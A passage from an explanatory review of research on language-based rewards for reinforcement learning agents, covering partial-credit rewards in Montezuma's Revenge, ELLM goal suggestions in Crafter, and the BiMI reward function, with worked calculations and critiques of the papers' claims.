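Huang and colleagues treat each instruction as a set of conditions. An action condition covers what the agent does (go down, walk right, jump), a state condition covers where it is and what it interacts with (the ladder, the belt, the rope), and a temporal condition covers the order. The agent follows the instruction only if it meets all of them. Going up the first ladder is a partial match because the agent uses the right object but takes the wrong action. Walking right on ordinary floor is the right action in the wrong place. Walking to the door at the start of the game is the right action in the right place, but it comes too early because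 the door needs the key.

One word can change the order an instruction requires. "Go down that ladder and walk right" puts the ladder first, while "go down that ladder after walking right" puts it second. Huang and colleagues propose writing such conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements that a sequence of events, such as a stretch of play, either satisfies or doesn't. If p means the agent goes down the ladder and q means it walks along the belt, "p and later q" is ◇(p ∧ ○◇q), where ◇ means "at some point" and ○ means "from the next moment".

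A neural network, by contrast, gives a score that changes gradually with its input. Suppose a network scores "go down that ladder" by combining evidence a for the action and o for the object, each between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 3a − 3o)).

The score is 0.88 with full evidence for both (a = 1 and o = 1) and 0.02 with no evidence for either. If the agent climbs up the ladder instead of down, a = 0 and o = 1, and the score is 0.27, about a third of the reward for the descent.

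Suppose a developer gives no reward for scores below 0.5. If the network barely recognises the ladder during a correct descent, so that o = 0.3, the score is 0.475 and the agent gets no reward. Jumping off a ledge where the network finds the same weak evidence of a ladder also scores 0.475. Huang and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can separate near misses from correct play that the network recognises badly. They add that the transformer networks usually used for this may handle order poorly, and that one number cannot show which condition failed.

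This argument establishes a tendency, which better training can weaken. Training on more near misses can make the score drop more steeply when one condition fails. Huang and colleagues trained their own model this way, as described below, and it made fewer mistakes.

### Three reward rules and a trained model

To measure what partial credit does, Huang and colleagues needed a scorer whose mistakes they could control. They wrote a program that compares the agent's actions and positions with stored examples of correct play for each sentence. It can follow any of three rules:

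- **Exact:** a reward of 1 for fully matching a sentence, in the right order.
- **Partial credit:** the same, plus 0.5 when either the action or the state matches, still in the right order.
- **Any order:** full and partial rewards for any sentence at any time.

The game's own reward was capped at 1 and had the same weight in training as the reward for matching instructions, so two partial matches were worth as much as the goal, before discounting.

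They also trained a real model, a classifier built from a pretrained sentence encoder, an object detector and a video encoder, because existing image-and-text models did badly on the game's cartoon graphics. They trained it on 5,000 of Goyal and colleagues' clips. To teach it about near misses, they replaced the verb or noun phrase in correct descriptions with a random one, although some of the new descriptions made no sense. Adding these examples raised precision, the share of accepted pairs that match, from 50% to 67%. It also raised recall, the share of matching pairs that the model accepts, from 40% to 80%.

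The model's precision of 67% could be much lower in actual play, where matching clips may be rarer than in the test. Huang and colleagues give its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on matching and on non-matching pairs, as 70%. With a recall of 80%, this implies that the model wrongly accepted 40% of the non-matching pairs. If 1% of the clips in actual play match the instruction, a model with these error rates is right in about 2% of the cases it accepts. The real figure would be higher if the test pairs were harder than ordinary play, which they may have been.

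The program scored the agent against one simple sentence at a time and moved on to the next when the score passed a threshold, so a wrong acceptance also made it move on too early. If it wrongly accepted that the agent had climbed down the ladder, it started scoring the agent against the sentence about the conveyor belt while the agent was still at the top of the ladder.

Huang and colleagues trained agents in three rooms, with ten random seeds per room and 20 million frames per run. Room A1 has laser gates that switch on and off, with a gem on the far side. In room B3, the agent must use two ropes and avoid a skull to reach a torch. They trained most agents using PPO with the exploration bonus from random network distillation.

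The measure of learning speed is the area under the learning curve,

AUC = (wins₀ + wins₁ + … + wins_T) / T,

where T is the number of training episodes, and training stops once the agent has won 1,500 times. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that each term counts the wins in one episode. On that reading, an agent that loses 1,000 episodes and then wins 1,500 in a row scores 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6. Because of the cap, a slow learner can't make up for a late start by continuing to win.

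| Rewards added to the game's own | AUC, room A1 | AUC, room A2 | AUC, room B3 | Average AUC | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0% |
| Exact instruction rewards, no bonus | not reported | 0.287 | not reported | not reported | 100% (A2 only) |
| Exploration bonus | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 ± 0.066 | 100% |
| Bonus and exact rewards | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 ± 0.073 | 100% |
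| Bonus and partial credit | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 ± 0.187 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and credit in any order | 0.152 | failed | failed | 0.051 ± 0.116 | 16.7% |
| Bonus and trained model | 0.174 | failed | 0.033 | 0.069 ± 0.139 | 16.7% |

Partial credit cut the average AUC to a third of its value with the bonus alone, and 8 of the 30 runs never reached the goal. In B3, all ten agents reached the goal but learned much more slowly, while in A2, three of the ten never reached it. Huang and colleagues saw agents in A2 collect false positive rewards and keep repeating the behaviour that produced them.

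Giving credit for instructions followed in any order was worse, and no agent reached the goal in A2. A map of the agents' movements shows them returning to where they could collect the reward for walking left to the door. The door is near the start, so this reward was much easier to find than any on the way to the key, but the door stayed locked.

The trained model also failed in every A2 run. Huang and colleagues argue that the simulated rule for partial credit captures how a real model behaves, because the movement map for the trained model's agents looks like the one for partial credit. The trained model's success rates, however, are closer to those for credit in any order. The simulations show that partial credit alone can seriously harm performance, but not how much of the trained model's failure came from partial matches rather than plain recognition errors.

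### What exact rewards achieved

The table shows that in room A2, PPO without any added reward failed in all ten runs, while PPO with exact instruction rewards and no exploration bonus succeeded in all ten. The instructions were enough to solve the exploration problem when the scorer made no mistakes. But the agents learned more slowly than with the exploration bonus, with an AUC of 0.287 compared with 0.633.

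When the agent already had the bonus, exact rewards added little. The average AUC rose from 0.550 to 0.608, and all of the gain came from room A1. The AUC hardly changed in B3, and in A2 the rewards significantly slowed learning, reducing the AUC from 0.633 to 0.571.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result in A2 to a route missing from the instructions. With only the exploration bonus, the agent learned to jump straight off the ledge instead of climbing down the first ladder. The instructions describe one way through the room, so exact rewards favour that way over others that work as well or better. For the real goal, the missing reward for the jump is a false negative. Huang and colleagues expect language rewards to help more when the text covers nearly all workable routes, as a manual or strategy guide might.

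Leaving intermediate steps out of the instructions did not significantly slow learning. Learning took longer and varied more between runs when the instructions left out a whole type of condition, for example by describing only places and no actions. An agent with a good exploration method can apparently fill in a missing step by itself, so occasional missing rewards may do little harm.

Someone who can read the game's internal state can easily write an exact scorer. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the first room into eight milestones and checks each with a short program. The program for the key checks that the key has disappeared from the screen and that the player is carrying more items, so a near miss cannot count. The agent earns credit for a milestone only if it is the next one in sequence. This method still has the problem with the unmentioned route, because the first two milestones are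 reaching the foot of the first ladder and climbing a ladder. It also needs reliable information about every object, which a learned reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

### The convergence argument

Huang and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about actor-critic training, in which one network (the critic) estimates future reward and another (the actor) chooses the actions. Their Theorem 4.1 divides all policies into three groups. Policies that reach the goal have probability P_goal and average return G_goal. Those that earn partial credit but never reach the goal have probability P_part and average return G_part. The rest earn nothing and have probability P_none.

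The critic's estimate Q approaches the average return over all three groups:

Q = P_part · G_part + P_goal · G_goal.

The probabilities sum to 1, so P_part = 1 − P_none − P_goal. Substituting this gives

Q = (1 − P_none) · G_part + (G_goal − G_part) · P_goal.

The actor's update multiplies Q by ∇π, the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Huang and colleagues interpret the first term as a pull in the wrong direction and the second as a pull towards the goal. As G_part rises, the wrong pull gets stronger, and the pull towards the goal gets weaker because the gap between success and partial credit narrows. As long as G_goal is larger than G_part, training should in theory still reach the goal, but later.

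Suppose success returns 5, partial credit returns 1, and the agent has a 0.001 chance of success and a 0.2 chance of partial credit. Then the expected return is Q = 0.2 × 1 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.205, and about 98% of it comes from partial credit.

The "convergence rate reduction" theorem usefully describes how partial credit can dominate the learning signal, but it does not prove that learning slows down. The substitution only rearranges a sum. Both terms multiply the same ∇π, so nothing in the equation makes the first term favor bad policies and the second favor good ones. The derivation also gives every action the same Q, whereas an agent learns by finding that some actions have a higher value than others.

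Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a more careful analysis of a simpler case, in which the policy picks one complete output and receives one reward. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's weight on an output grows at the rate

(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's current average reward).

If we treat each kind of play as one output and use the same numbers, the weight on success grows at 0.001 × (5 − 0.205) ≈ 0.005 and the weight on partial credit at 0.2 × (1 − 0.205) ≈ 0.159, about 33 times as fast. Without partial credit, only the weight on success would grow. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. In experiments with language models, they found that rewarding partly correct answers can harm training when the initial model is noticeably more likely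 to give those than fully correct ones. An untrained agent in a hard-exploration game is likewise noticeably more likely to earn partial credit than to succeed.

Their analysis also shows that a false reward does no harm when it falls on an output the policy almost never produces, or when it is below the policy's initial average reward. In the second case, training steers the policy away from the output because it scores below average. In a sparse game the initial average is close to zero, so nearly any positive false reward is above it. The analysis assumes a single decision with exact gradients, so it does not settle what happens over the hundreds of decisions in room A2.

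### A reward that the program never takes back

Huang and colleagues also claim that rewards for following instructions are potential-based, which would mean that they leave the best policy unchanged. Their Proposition 3.5 writes the reward as

F = Φ(now) − Φ(one step earlier) / γ,

where Φ is the number of the instruction step that the agent is working on, times a constant. With the constant set to 1 and γ = 0.99, moving from the first step to the second gives 2 − 1/0.99 ≈ 0.99. Each further moment spent on the second step costs about 0.02, and returning to the first costs about 1.02.

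The rewards in the experiment do not meet this condition, because the program never takes back a reward it has given for a full or partial match. The rules give 1, 0.5 or 0, and the published settings limit the language reward to between 0 and 1, so it can never be negative.

The unmentioned route in room A2 shows how this can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in 280 steps by jumping off the ledge or in 300 by taking the ladder. With only a goal reward of 1, the jump is better, at 0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.060 against 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If the agent also gets a reward of 1 for going down the ladder at step 20, the ladder route is worth 0.049 + 0.818 = 0.867, ignoring the other sentences, while the jump is still worth 0.060. A true potential-based reward would change both routes' values by the same amount.

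*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains a result Grześ showed in 2017: the guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy can fail if an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential, since no later step subtracts that amount. Suppose Φ counts completed sentences and an agent dies after four sentences at step 100. It keeps 4 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.46. An agent that completes all five sentences and reaches the goal at step 200 gets (5 + 1) × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80, so dying early is better. Setting the potential to zero on the last step fixes this. LEARN has the right form, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) counts it among the methods that preserve the best policy, but LEARN's published formula makes no exception for the last step.

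Huang and colleagues avoid the usual form, γΦ(next) − Φ(now), because they believe it needs a fixed potential, while their reward model changes during training. However, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews results showing that the guarantee still holds for a changing potential if each step's shaping reward is the discounted new potential of the next state minus the old potential of the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on everything the agent has done so far. A developer could therefore use the number of sentences completed in order as the potential.

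Huang and colleagues found that partial credit is harmful when the agent keeps it. They did not test how much harm would remain if the agent lost that credit at later steps.

### Where language rewards helped

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on the task. They describe room A1 as easier than the other two and report that agents with language rewards learned faster there. With exact rewards, the AUC rose from 0.201 to 0.433. The agent has to wait in this room for the laser gates to switch off, and the forum's advice is mostly to be patient. This may be why the exploration bonus did worse here than in the other rooms, since a bonus for novelty gives the agent little reason to wait.

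The averages for flawed rewards in A1 combine runs that reached the goal with runs that never did. With partial credit, the AUC was 0.225, about the same as with the bonus alone, but only half of the runs reached the goal. A run that never reaches the goal has an AUC of 0, so the successful runs must have averaged about 0.45, more than twice the score of the bonus alone. The same calculation for the trained model, which reached the goal in four of ten runs, gives about 0.44. In this room, flawed language rewards sped up learning in some runs and prevented it in others, while all ten agents with only the exploration bonus reached the goal.

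Huang and colleagues suggest that false positives may matter less when the agent has fewer actions to choose from, and that even a flawed language reward may be worthwhile where exploration is dangerous or expensive. Their experiments covered only three rooms of one game, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

One proposal for future reward models is to replace the single score with a separate label for each condition. An agent that climbed up the first ladder instead of down would then get a positive label for the object and a negative one for the action, and the developer could withhold the reward unless every label was positive. This would still depend on the accuracy of each label. If the action label is wrongly positive for one upward climb in ten, the agent gets the full reward for that climb.

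## Rewards for goals proposed by a language model in Crafter

The instructions for Montezuma's Revenge came from people who already knew the way to the key. Without such instructions, a developer can ask a language model what a sensible player would do next and reward the agent for doing it. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, mainly in the game Crafter. The method can give wrong credit if the language model proposes a useless goal, or if the program that checks goals marks one as met by mistake.

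### Twenty-two achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Each episode uses a new random map of 64 × 64 squares, so an agent cannot memorise a route. The agent sees only the nearby squares and has to find food and water, sleep safely, fight off monsters, gather materials and make tools.

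Crafter has 22 achievements, and many of them depend on earlier ones. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe made at the table. The game gives a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode, and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point regained or lost. An agent acting at random unlocks a few of the easy achievements, but it is very unlikely to collect a diamond, just as it is very unlikely to reach the rewards in Montezuma's Revenge.

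Hafner summarises an agent's performance with a score based on the percentage of episodes sᵢ in which it unlocks achievement i:

score = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) / 22] − 1.

This scoring favors agents that unlock many different achievements. An agent that always unlocks 11 achievements and no others scores √101 − 1, or about 9%. Human experts scored 50.5%. Agents trained for a million steps on the RND exploration bonus, without the game's reward, scored 2.0%, barely above the 1.6% for random play. Rewarding novelty may have helped so little because every Crafter episode has new scenery, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge a new screen usually means a new room.

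### From a suggestion to a reward

Du and colleagues call their method ELLM, for Exploring with Large Language Models. The agent first trains without any reward from the game. At each step:

1. A program describes the situation in words, listing the objects in view, the object in front of the player, the inventory and any low health levels.
2. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, receives this description with a list of allowed verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" It returns a list of goals.
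3. The program deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second program writes a caption for the action, such as "eat cow".
5. Sentence-BERT, a network that turns text into vectors, encodes the caption and the goals, and the program compares them.

Let c be the caption, g₁ to g_k the remaining goals and E the encoder. The similarity between the caption and a goal is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

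Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

The reward is the largest of Δ(c, g₁), …, Δ(c, g_k) if that value exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the player is facing grass, with water, a cow and a diamond in view and a plant in the inventory. For this scene, the worked example in the prompt lists four goals: drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. If Codex suggests the same goals and the agent chops the grass, the caption "chop grass" matches a goal exactly, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the agent gets a reward of 1. The program then removes that goal from the list for the rest of the episode. If the agent had tried to drink the grass instead, the caption "drink grass" would share a word with two of the goals, and the cosine similarity might be 0.7. The agent would get no reward because the threshold was 0.99.

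Deleting each goal once the agent achieves it is essential. The agent can then earn a reward of at most 1 per episode for chopping grass and has to do something else to earn more. When Du and colleagues removed this rule, the agents learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and explored little else.

### Useless and missing goals

Du and colleagues sorted the goals that Codex suggested, and the goals for which the agent received a reward, into four kinds:

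| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

The check removed nearly all the goals that the agent could not carry out, since no action produces a caption that matches them. It did not remove pointless goals, because the program counts an action as successful if the agent tries it in front of the right object. An agent standing in front of grass can always "mine grass", for example. The share of goals that go against common sense was therefore twice as high among rewarded goals as among suggested ones. The agent did what Codex suggested, so these rewards are not false positives for the goal being scored, but they do not guide the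 agent towards the achievements.

The original prompt's examples contained seven suggested goals, six of which were among the ten good goals that earned the agent rewards. Du and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt with longer instructions and only two example goals. With this prompt, the share of good suggestions fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewards went to goals against common sense. The agents still unlocked about as many achievements as before, probably because they could earn the reward for each goal only once per episode, so a pointless goal could distract them only briefly.

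Missing goals may have done more harm. Codex never generated the goal of making a wood pickaxe, so the agent got no reward for the step that leads to stone, the furnace, iron tools and the diamond. Du and colleagues warn that if a goal like this is missing, an agent may never learn a key skill. They suggest adding a novelty bonus, which would give the agent some reason to try actions that aren't among the generated goals.

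Results from their second environment, Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies misplaced objects, support the same conclusion. A language model judged, yes or no, whether each object belonged in each place, and the agent was rewarded for the placements the model approved. The model rejected between 88% and 94% of the wrong placements in all four tasks. It approved 86% and 88% of the right placements in the first two tasks, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. The agents did much better in the first two tasks, and Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's accuracy. Four tasks with different objects are weak evidence, but performance in them followed the false negative rate more closely than the false positive rate.

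### Captions that match the wrong goal

Errors in checking were rare with the programmed captions. An agent that tried to mine stone without a pickaxe could still get the reward for "mine stone", because it had chosen the right action in front of the right object. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn studied this kind of partial match in Montezuma's Revenge; here the missing condition is the tool. Du and colleagues attribute to it the 1.1% of rewards that went to goals that were wrong for the situation. It also makes the missing suggestion a bigger problem, since the agent could be rewarded for mining stone without making the pickaxe.

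To test less reliable captions, Du and colleagues trained a network to write them. The network took the screens before and after the action, along with changes in the inventory and in the set of nearby objects, and produced sentences such as "You collected a sapling from the ground." They trained it on 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. The wording of these captions varies more than that of short phrases like "chop grass", so a correct caption seldom matches a goal word for word. Du and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5, which also let in more wrong matches.

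The captioner missed an average of 11% of true achievements when tested on play by an expert agent, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement. Its false positive rate was "rather high", particularly for goals that shared words such as "wood", "stone" or "collect".

The human captions for chopping grass described the result, a sapling, instead of the action, so the program never recognised "chop grass" when the agent did it. But when the agent chopped a tree, the program usually credited it with "chop grass" as well as "chop tree". If "chop grass" is on the list of goals and "chop tree" is not, the agent gets a reward for chopping a tree and none for chopping grass.

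Loose matching can also make bad suggestions more harmful. "Make wood" is impossible in Crafter, so with exact captions it never earns a reward. With a threshold of 0.5, the caption "You built a sword out of wood" might be close enough to the suggestion to earn one.

Agents trained with the learned captioner unlocked fewer achievements than those trained with programmed captions, but still did fairly well. Du and colleagues conclude that ELLM is robust to imperfect captions overall. However, the test was mild. It had three runs, the captioner still received the inventory and nearby objects from the game, and it captioned only actions that the program had already judged successful. A captioner that works from the screen alone could also report an achievement when an action fails.

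### Results against exploration bonuses

During pretraining, the ELLM agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode, averaged over five runs. Agents trained on RND or on APT, another bonus for unfamiliar states, unlocked fewer than three. Du and colleagues also trained two agents whose rewards came from exact, hand-written checks and stopped after the first success in an episode:

- The "Novelty" agent earned rewards for any verb and object it could combine, including drinking a tree. It unlocked fewer than three achievements.
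- The "Oracle" agent earned rewards only for sensible goals that suited the situation. It unlocked about nine.

The Novelty agent did badly even though its checks were exact, so accurate checking is not enough when most of the goals are useless. ELLM's advantage came from narrowing the goals. The gap between six and nine roughly measures how much ELLM's remaining errors reduced its performance, including the goals that Codex never suggested.

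Du and colleagues used the pretrained agents to help with seven later tasks, such as placing a table, attacking a cow and chopping four trees in a row. Continuing to train the pretrained policy worked poorly for every method. Because pretraining had given the agent frequent rewards and the new task gave few, further training made its usual actions less likely, including useful ones such as moving around to reach objects. Du and colleagues got better results by training a new agent from scratch and letting the pretrained policy choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions.

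With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between tasks and runs. The version that did best on average received a list of the subgoals for each task, which the agents trained on exploration bonuses did not have. Every pretraining method failed to mine stone when the only reward was for the stone itself, so Du and colleagues added rewards for the steps leading up to it. Mining stone requires the wood pickaxe, which Codex never suggested.

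### What the experiment supplied

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that ELLM succeeded in a simplified setting with internal game information, a reduced action space and hand-made combined actions. They report that agents using ELLM's approach in the unmodified game did no better than agents with only an exploration bonus. However, ELLM's setting had more actions than standard Crafter, which has 17, including a single "do" action whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced "do" with verb-noun combinations, such as "chop tree" and "drink water", which brought the total to 260. This made exploration harder, because most combinations are nonsense, and gave a language model with common sense more opportunity to help. The comparison with exploration bonuses in this modified game therefore favours ELLM.

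The combined actions made checking much easier. The name of the action serves as the caption, and the prompt specifies which verbs Codex should use, so captions and goals are short phrases in the same vocabulary, which made a threshold of 0.99 workable. With the original "do" action, the program would have had to infer from changes in the game whether the player had attacked, eaten or collected something. Each goal also corresponds to one final action, so the checker doesn't have to judge a long sequence or the order of its parts, as it would for an instruction such as "go down the ladder and walk right". *DSADF* (2025), a later system in which GPT-4o assigns rewards for progress on subtasks in Crafter, also ties each action to a verb and a noun.

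The program read the objects in view directly from the game's internal information, so it could not make perceptual errors such as mistaking a plant for a tree. It counted an action as a success only if the right object was in front of the player. Du and colleagues also strengthened the player's attacks and cut the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one, but these changes had little effect on the results and did not alter the ranking of the methods.

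### A newer language model

In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran ELLM with a more recent language model, DeepSeek-V3, in a faster version of Crafter. After five million steps, ELLM scored 28.4 ± 2.5%, against 24.8 ± 5.7% for PPO without a language model. The ranges overlap, and neither method got beyond the sixth of the game's eight levels of achievements. To save time and money, Qi and colleagues asked for new goals only every 200 steps, so some goals may have been out of date when the agent acted. ELLM's advantage was much smaller than in the original experiment, where the competing agents had to explore without the game's own rewards.

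Qi and colleagues' own method uses a language model's goals without rewarding the agent for meeting them. The language model writes a program that lists goals in order of priority. The agent receives these goals as input, and a second language model decides which actions fit them so the program can block the rest. A bad goal cannot produce a false reward, but it can prevent the agent from taking a useful action. After ten million steps, agents scored 38.5% with strict blocking, 40.0% with no blocking, and 43.9% when the program sometimes let blocked actions through.

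## Stricter and more accurate image–text rewards

ELLM compared a goal with a caption that a program wrote using the game's internal information. A developer can avoid captions by comparing the screen directly with the instruction. CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns pictures and sentences into vectors, and the cosine similarity between the screen's vector and the instruction's vector is the score. A picture of the right object in the wrong situation can still score highly.

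In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, which criticised ELLM's simplified setting, Huang and colleagues trained agents on such scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a maze called Minigrid. In all three, these agents did worse than agents given only an exploration bonus, and in Montezuma's Revenge they were even rewarded for falling off cliffs. One response is to give rewards less readily, and another is to use a more accurate network. Huang and colleagues tried the first with a reward function called BiMI (Binary Mutual Information).

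### How BiMI calculates the reward

The program scores the agent against a list of instructions, one at a time. Without BiMI, the agent receives the similarity score as a reward at each step until it has collected 2.0 for that instruction, and the program then moves on to the next one. An agent that stands where the score is 0.25 collects the full 2.0 in eight steps, and the program treats the instruction as done.

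BiMI first replaces the score with a binary reward. Huang and colleagues set a threshold that about 90% of calibration examples pass, where each example is a pair of play and instruction known to match. For example, if ten matching pairs score 0.21, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.34, a threshold of 0.25 accepts nine of them. During training, a score of 0.24 then gives a reward of 0, and scores of 0.26 and 0.34 both give a reward of 1.

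The program gives this reward only once per instruction, when the score reaches the threshold, and then moves to the next instruction. An agent standing in the wrong place can therefore receive at most one false reward for that instruction in an episode, but a wrong match still advances the program too early.

The last part is a discount for instructions that pass the threshold often. If the network keeps detecting "climb the ladder" while the agent does other things, a match with that instruction says little about what the agent is doing. Huang and colleagues express this with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For an instruction l and a stretch of play τ, it is the average of

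log p(l | τ) − log p(l),

where p(l | τ) is how strongly the network thinks τ fulfils l, and p(l) is how common matches with l are in general. The logarithm would make rewards for very rare instructions very large. At p(l) = 0.001, for example, −ln p(l) is about 6.9. Huang and colleagues therefore use a version without logarithms, which keeps training more stable. With q̂ as the threshold, the final formula is

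reward = max(B − p(l), 0),

where B is 1 if the similarity score is at least q̂ and 0 otherwise. The program estimates p(l) from games played by the previous version of the policy, since it can't know the frequencies for an episode that is still going on.

Suppose there are five instructions, and the agent's play passes the threshold for the first on 30% of steps and for each of the others on 5%. If p(l) is a probability distribution over the instructions, as mutual information requires, it is each instruction's share of all matches, which is 30/50 = 0.6 for the first and 5/50 = 0.1 for each of the others. A match earns 1 − p(l), so the first instruction earns 0.4 and any other earns 0.9. One version of the paper divides by the number of steps in the episode instead, which discounts the rewards less, to 0.7 and 0.95.

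The discount makes the reward respond to the policy even though the reward model is frozen. If the agent spends more time at a view that the network misreads, p(l) rises and the reward for that view falls. However, the discount is weak against rare errors. A false match with a share of 1% still receives a reward of 0.99. Because the agent is rewarded only once, it has no reason to stay at the misread view afterward, so exploiting the error need not raise p(l) much.

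### What the 90% setting guarantees

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses known calibration examples to limit how often a model makes a particular kind of error, in this case rejecting a correct example. If new correct examples come from the same source as the calibration examples, at least 90% of them should pass.

This guarantee puts no limit on false positives. A useless network that gives every pair the same score would meet it perfectly, because all the correct pairs would pass the threshold, but all the wrong pairs would pass too. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong pairs but also more correct ones. In the example with ten pairs, a threshold of 0.29 rejects five of them. How many false positives a higher threshold prevents depends on the scores of wrong pairs, which a calibration set of correct pairs does not include.

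Even the limit on missed examples may not hold during training. For Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues themselves wrote the instructions for recordings of expert play. A half-trained agent soon does things that an expert rarely does, such as hanging from the rope at an odd angle or dropping off a ledge next to the ladder. The calibration examples give little evidence of how the network scores these scenes.

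The paper's pseudocode doesn't match the stated guarantee. It sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject about nine correct pairs in ten. But the networks used in the main experiments recognised 95% to 98% of the correct pairs in a separate test set, so Huang and colleagues probably used the lower threshold described in the text.

In the same test, precision, the share of accepted pairs that were correct, was 83% to 88% in Montezuma's Revenge, 70% to 73% in Minigrid and 98% in Crafter. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are lower than these percentages imply, so the figures may have been averaged in different ways. If the percentages are accurate, they were poor predictors of training results, because Crafter had the most precise networks but the language rewards did the most harm there compared with no added reward.

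Similar thresholds can be used with models that answer in words. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics paper, counts an attempt as successful only if the judge model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

### Results in three games

Huang and colleagues tested BiMI with two reward models based on CLIP. Pixl2R scores only the latest screen, while ELLM-, a variant of ELLM, scores several recent screens together. They also trained versions built on X-CLIP, a related network for video, but in Crafter and Minigrid only about a fifth of the pairs that these versions accepted were correct. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on about 80,000 labelled examples each for Crafter and Minigrid, and on about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

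In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent followed 97 instructions. In Crafter, a fixed list of instructions led to the diamond. Each Minigrid task had nine small rooms, and the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order to get any reward from the game.

The results apply Crafter's scoring formula to the success rate for each instruction. The game's internal information determines success, so the score measures real progress. DEIR is an exploration bonus, and "binary" means that the reward uses the threshold and is given only once, without the discount. The last two rows come from a separate table that does not report spreads.

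| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 ± 0.003 | 12.4 ± 2.43 | 9.40 ± 0.022 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 ± 0.009 | 31.2 ± 2.04 | 10.7 ± 0.784 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 ± 0.022 | 37.5 ± 7.83 | 7.95 ± 0.351 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 ± 0.009 | 17.3 ± 0.51 | 10.4 ± 1.015 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 ± 0.016 | 57.7 ± 2.15 | 11.0 ± 0.190 |
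| ELLM- | 0.150 ± 0.004 | 19.4 ± 10.06 | 10.8 ± 1.017 |
| ELLM-, binary | 0.151 ± 0.016 | 29.7 ± 1.29 | 11.1 ± 0.601 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 ± 0.014 | 33.6 ± 3.99 | 9.42 ± 0.267 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 ± 0.029 | 30.9 ± 3.50 | 11.8 ± 1.152 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 ± 0.078 | 56.2 ± 6.19 | 13.1 ± 0.393 |
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Huang and colleagues report that the binary reward improved scores by an average of 36.5% across both models and all three games. Nearly all of this improvement comes from Minigrid, where the gains were 151% and 53%. The average gain in the other two games is below 4%, and in Montezuma's Revenge the binary reward made no clear difference to either model.

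They report that the discount added another 23% outside Crafter. That figure appears to be an average of gains in percentage points of the original models' scores. Compared with the binary reward, the discount raised scores by about 14% on average in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. The gains in Montezuma's Revenge are no larger than the spreads.

BiMI concentrated rewards at key locations in Montezuma's Revenge and gave agents very little for falling off cliffs. Without the exploration bonus, however, scores rose only slightly. Huang and colleagues explain that a strict reward removes false positive rewards but leaves the agent with few rewards of any kind, so exploration remains hard.

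BiMI and DEIR worked much better together. In Montezuma's Revenge, adding DEIR to the original Pixl2R model raised the score from 0.142 to 0.176, while BiMI with DEIR reached 0.267. Agents with both also picked up the key in the first room more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that BiMI's rare rewards serve as anchor points and DEIR's bonus encourages exploration between them. In the original models, frequent false rewards drew the agent away from exploring.

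### Comparison with the exploration bonus alone

The percentages in Huang and colleagues' results table compare each agent with one trained on the original language reward, which was often worse than no language reward at all. The best combination in Minigrid, for example, appears as a 364% improvement. Someone deciding whether to use BiMI would want to know what it adds to a good exploration bonus:

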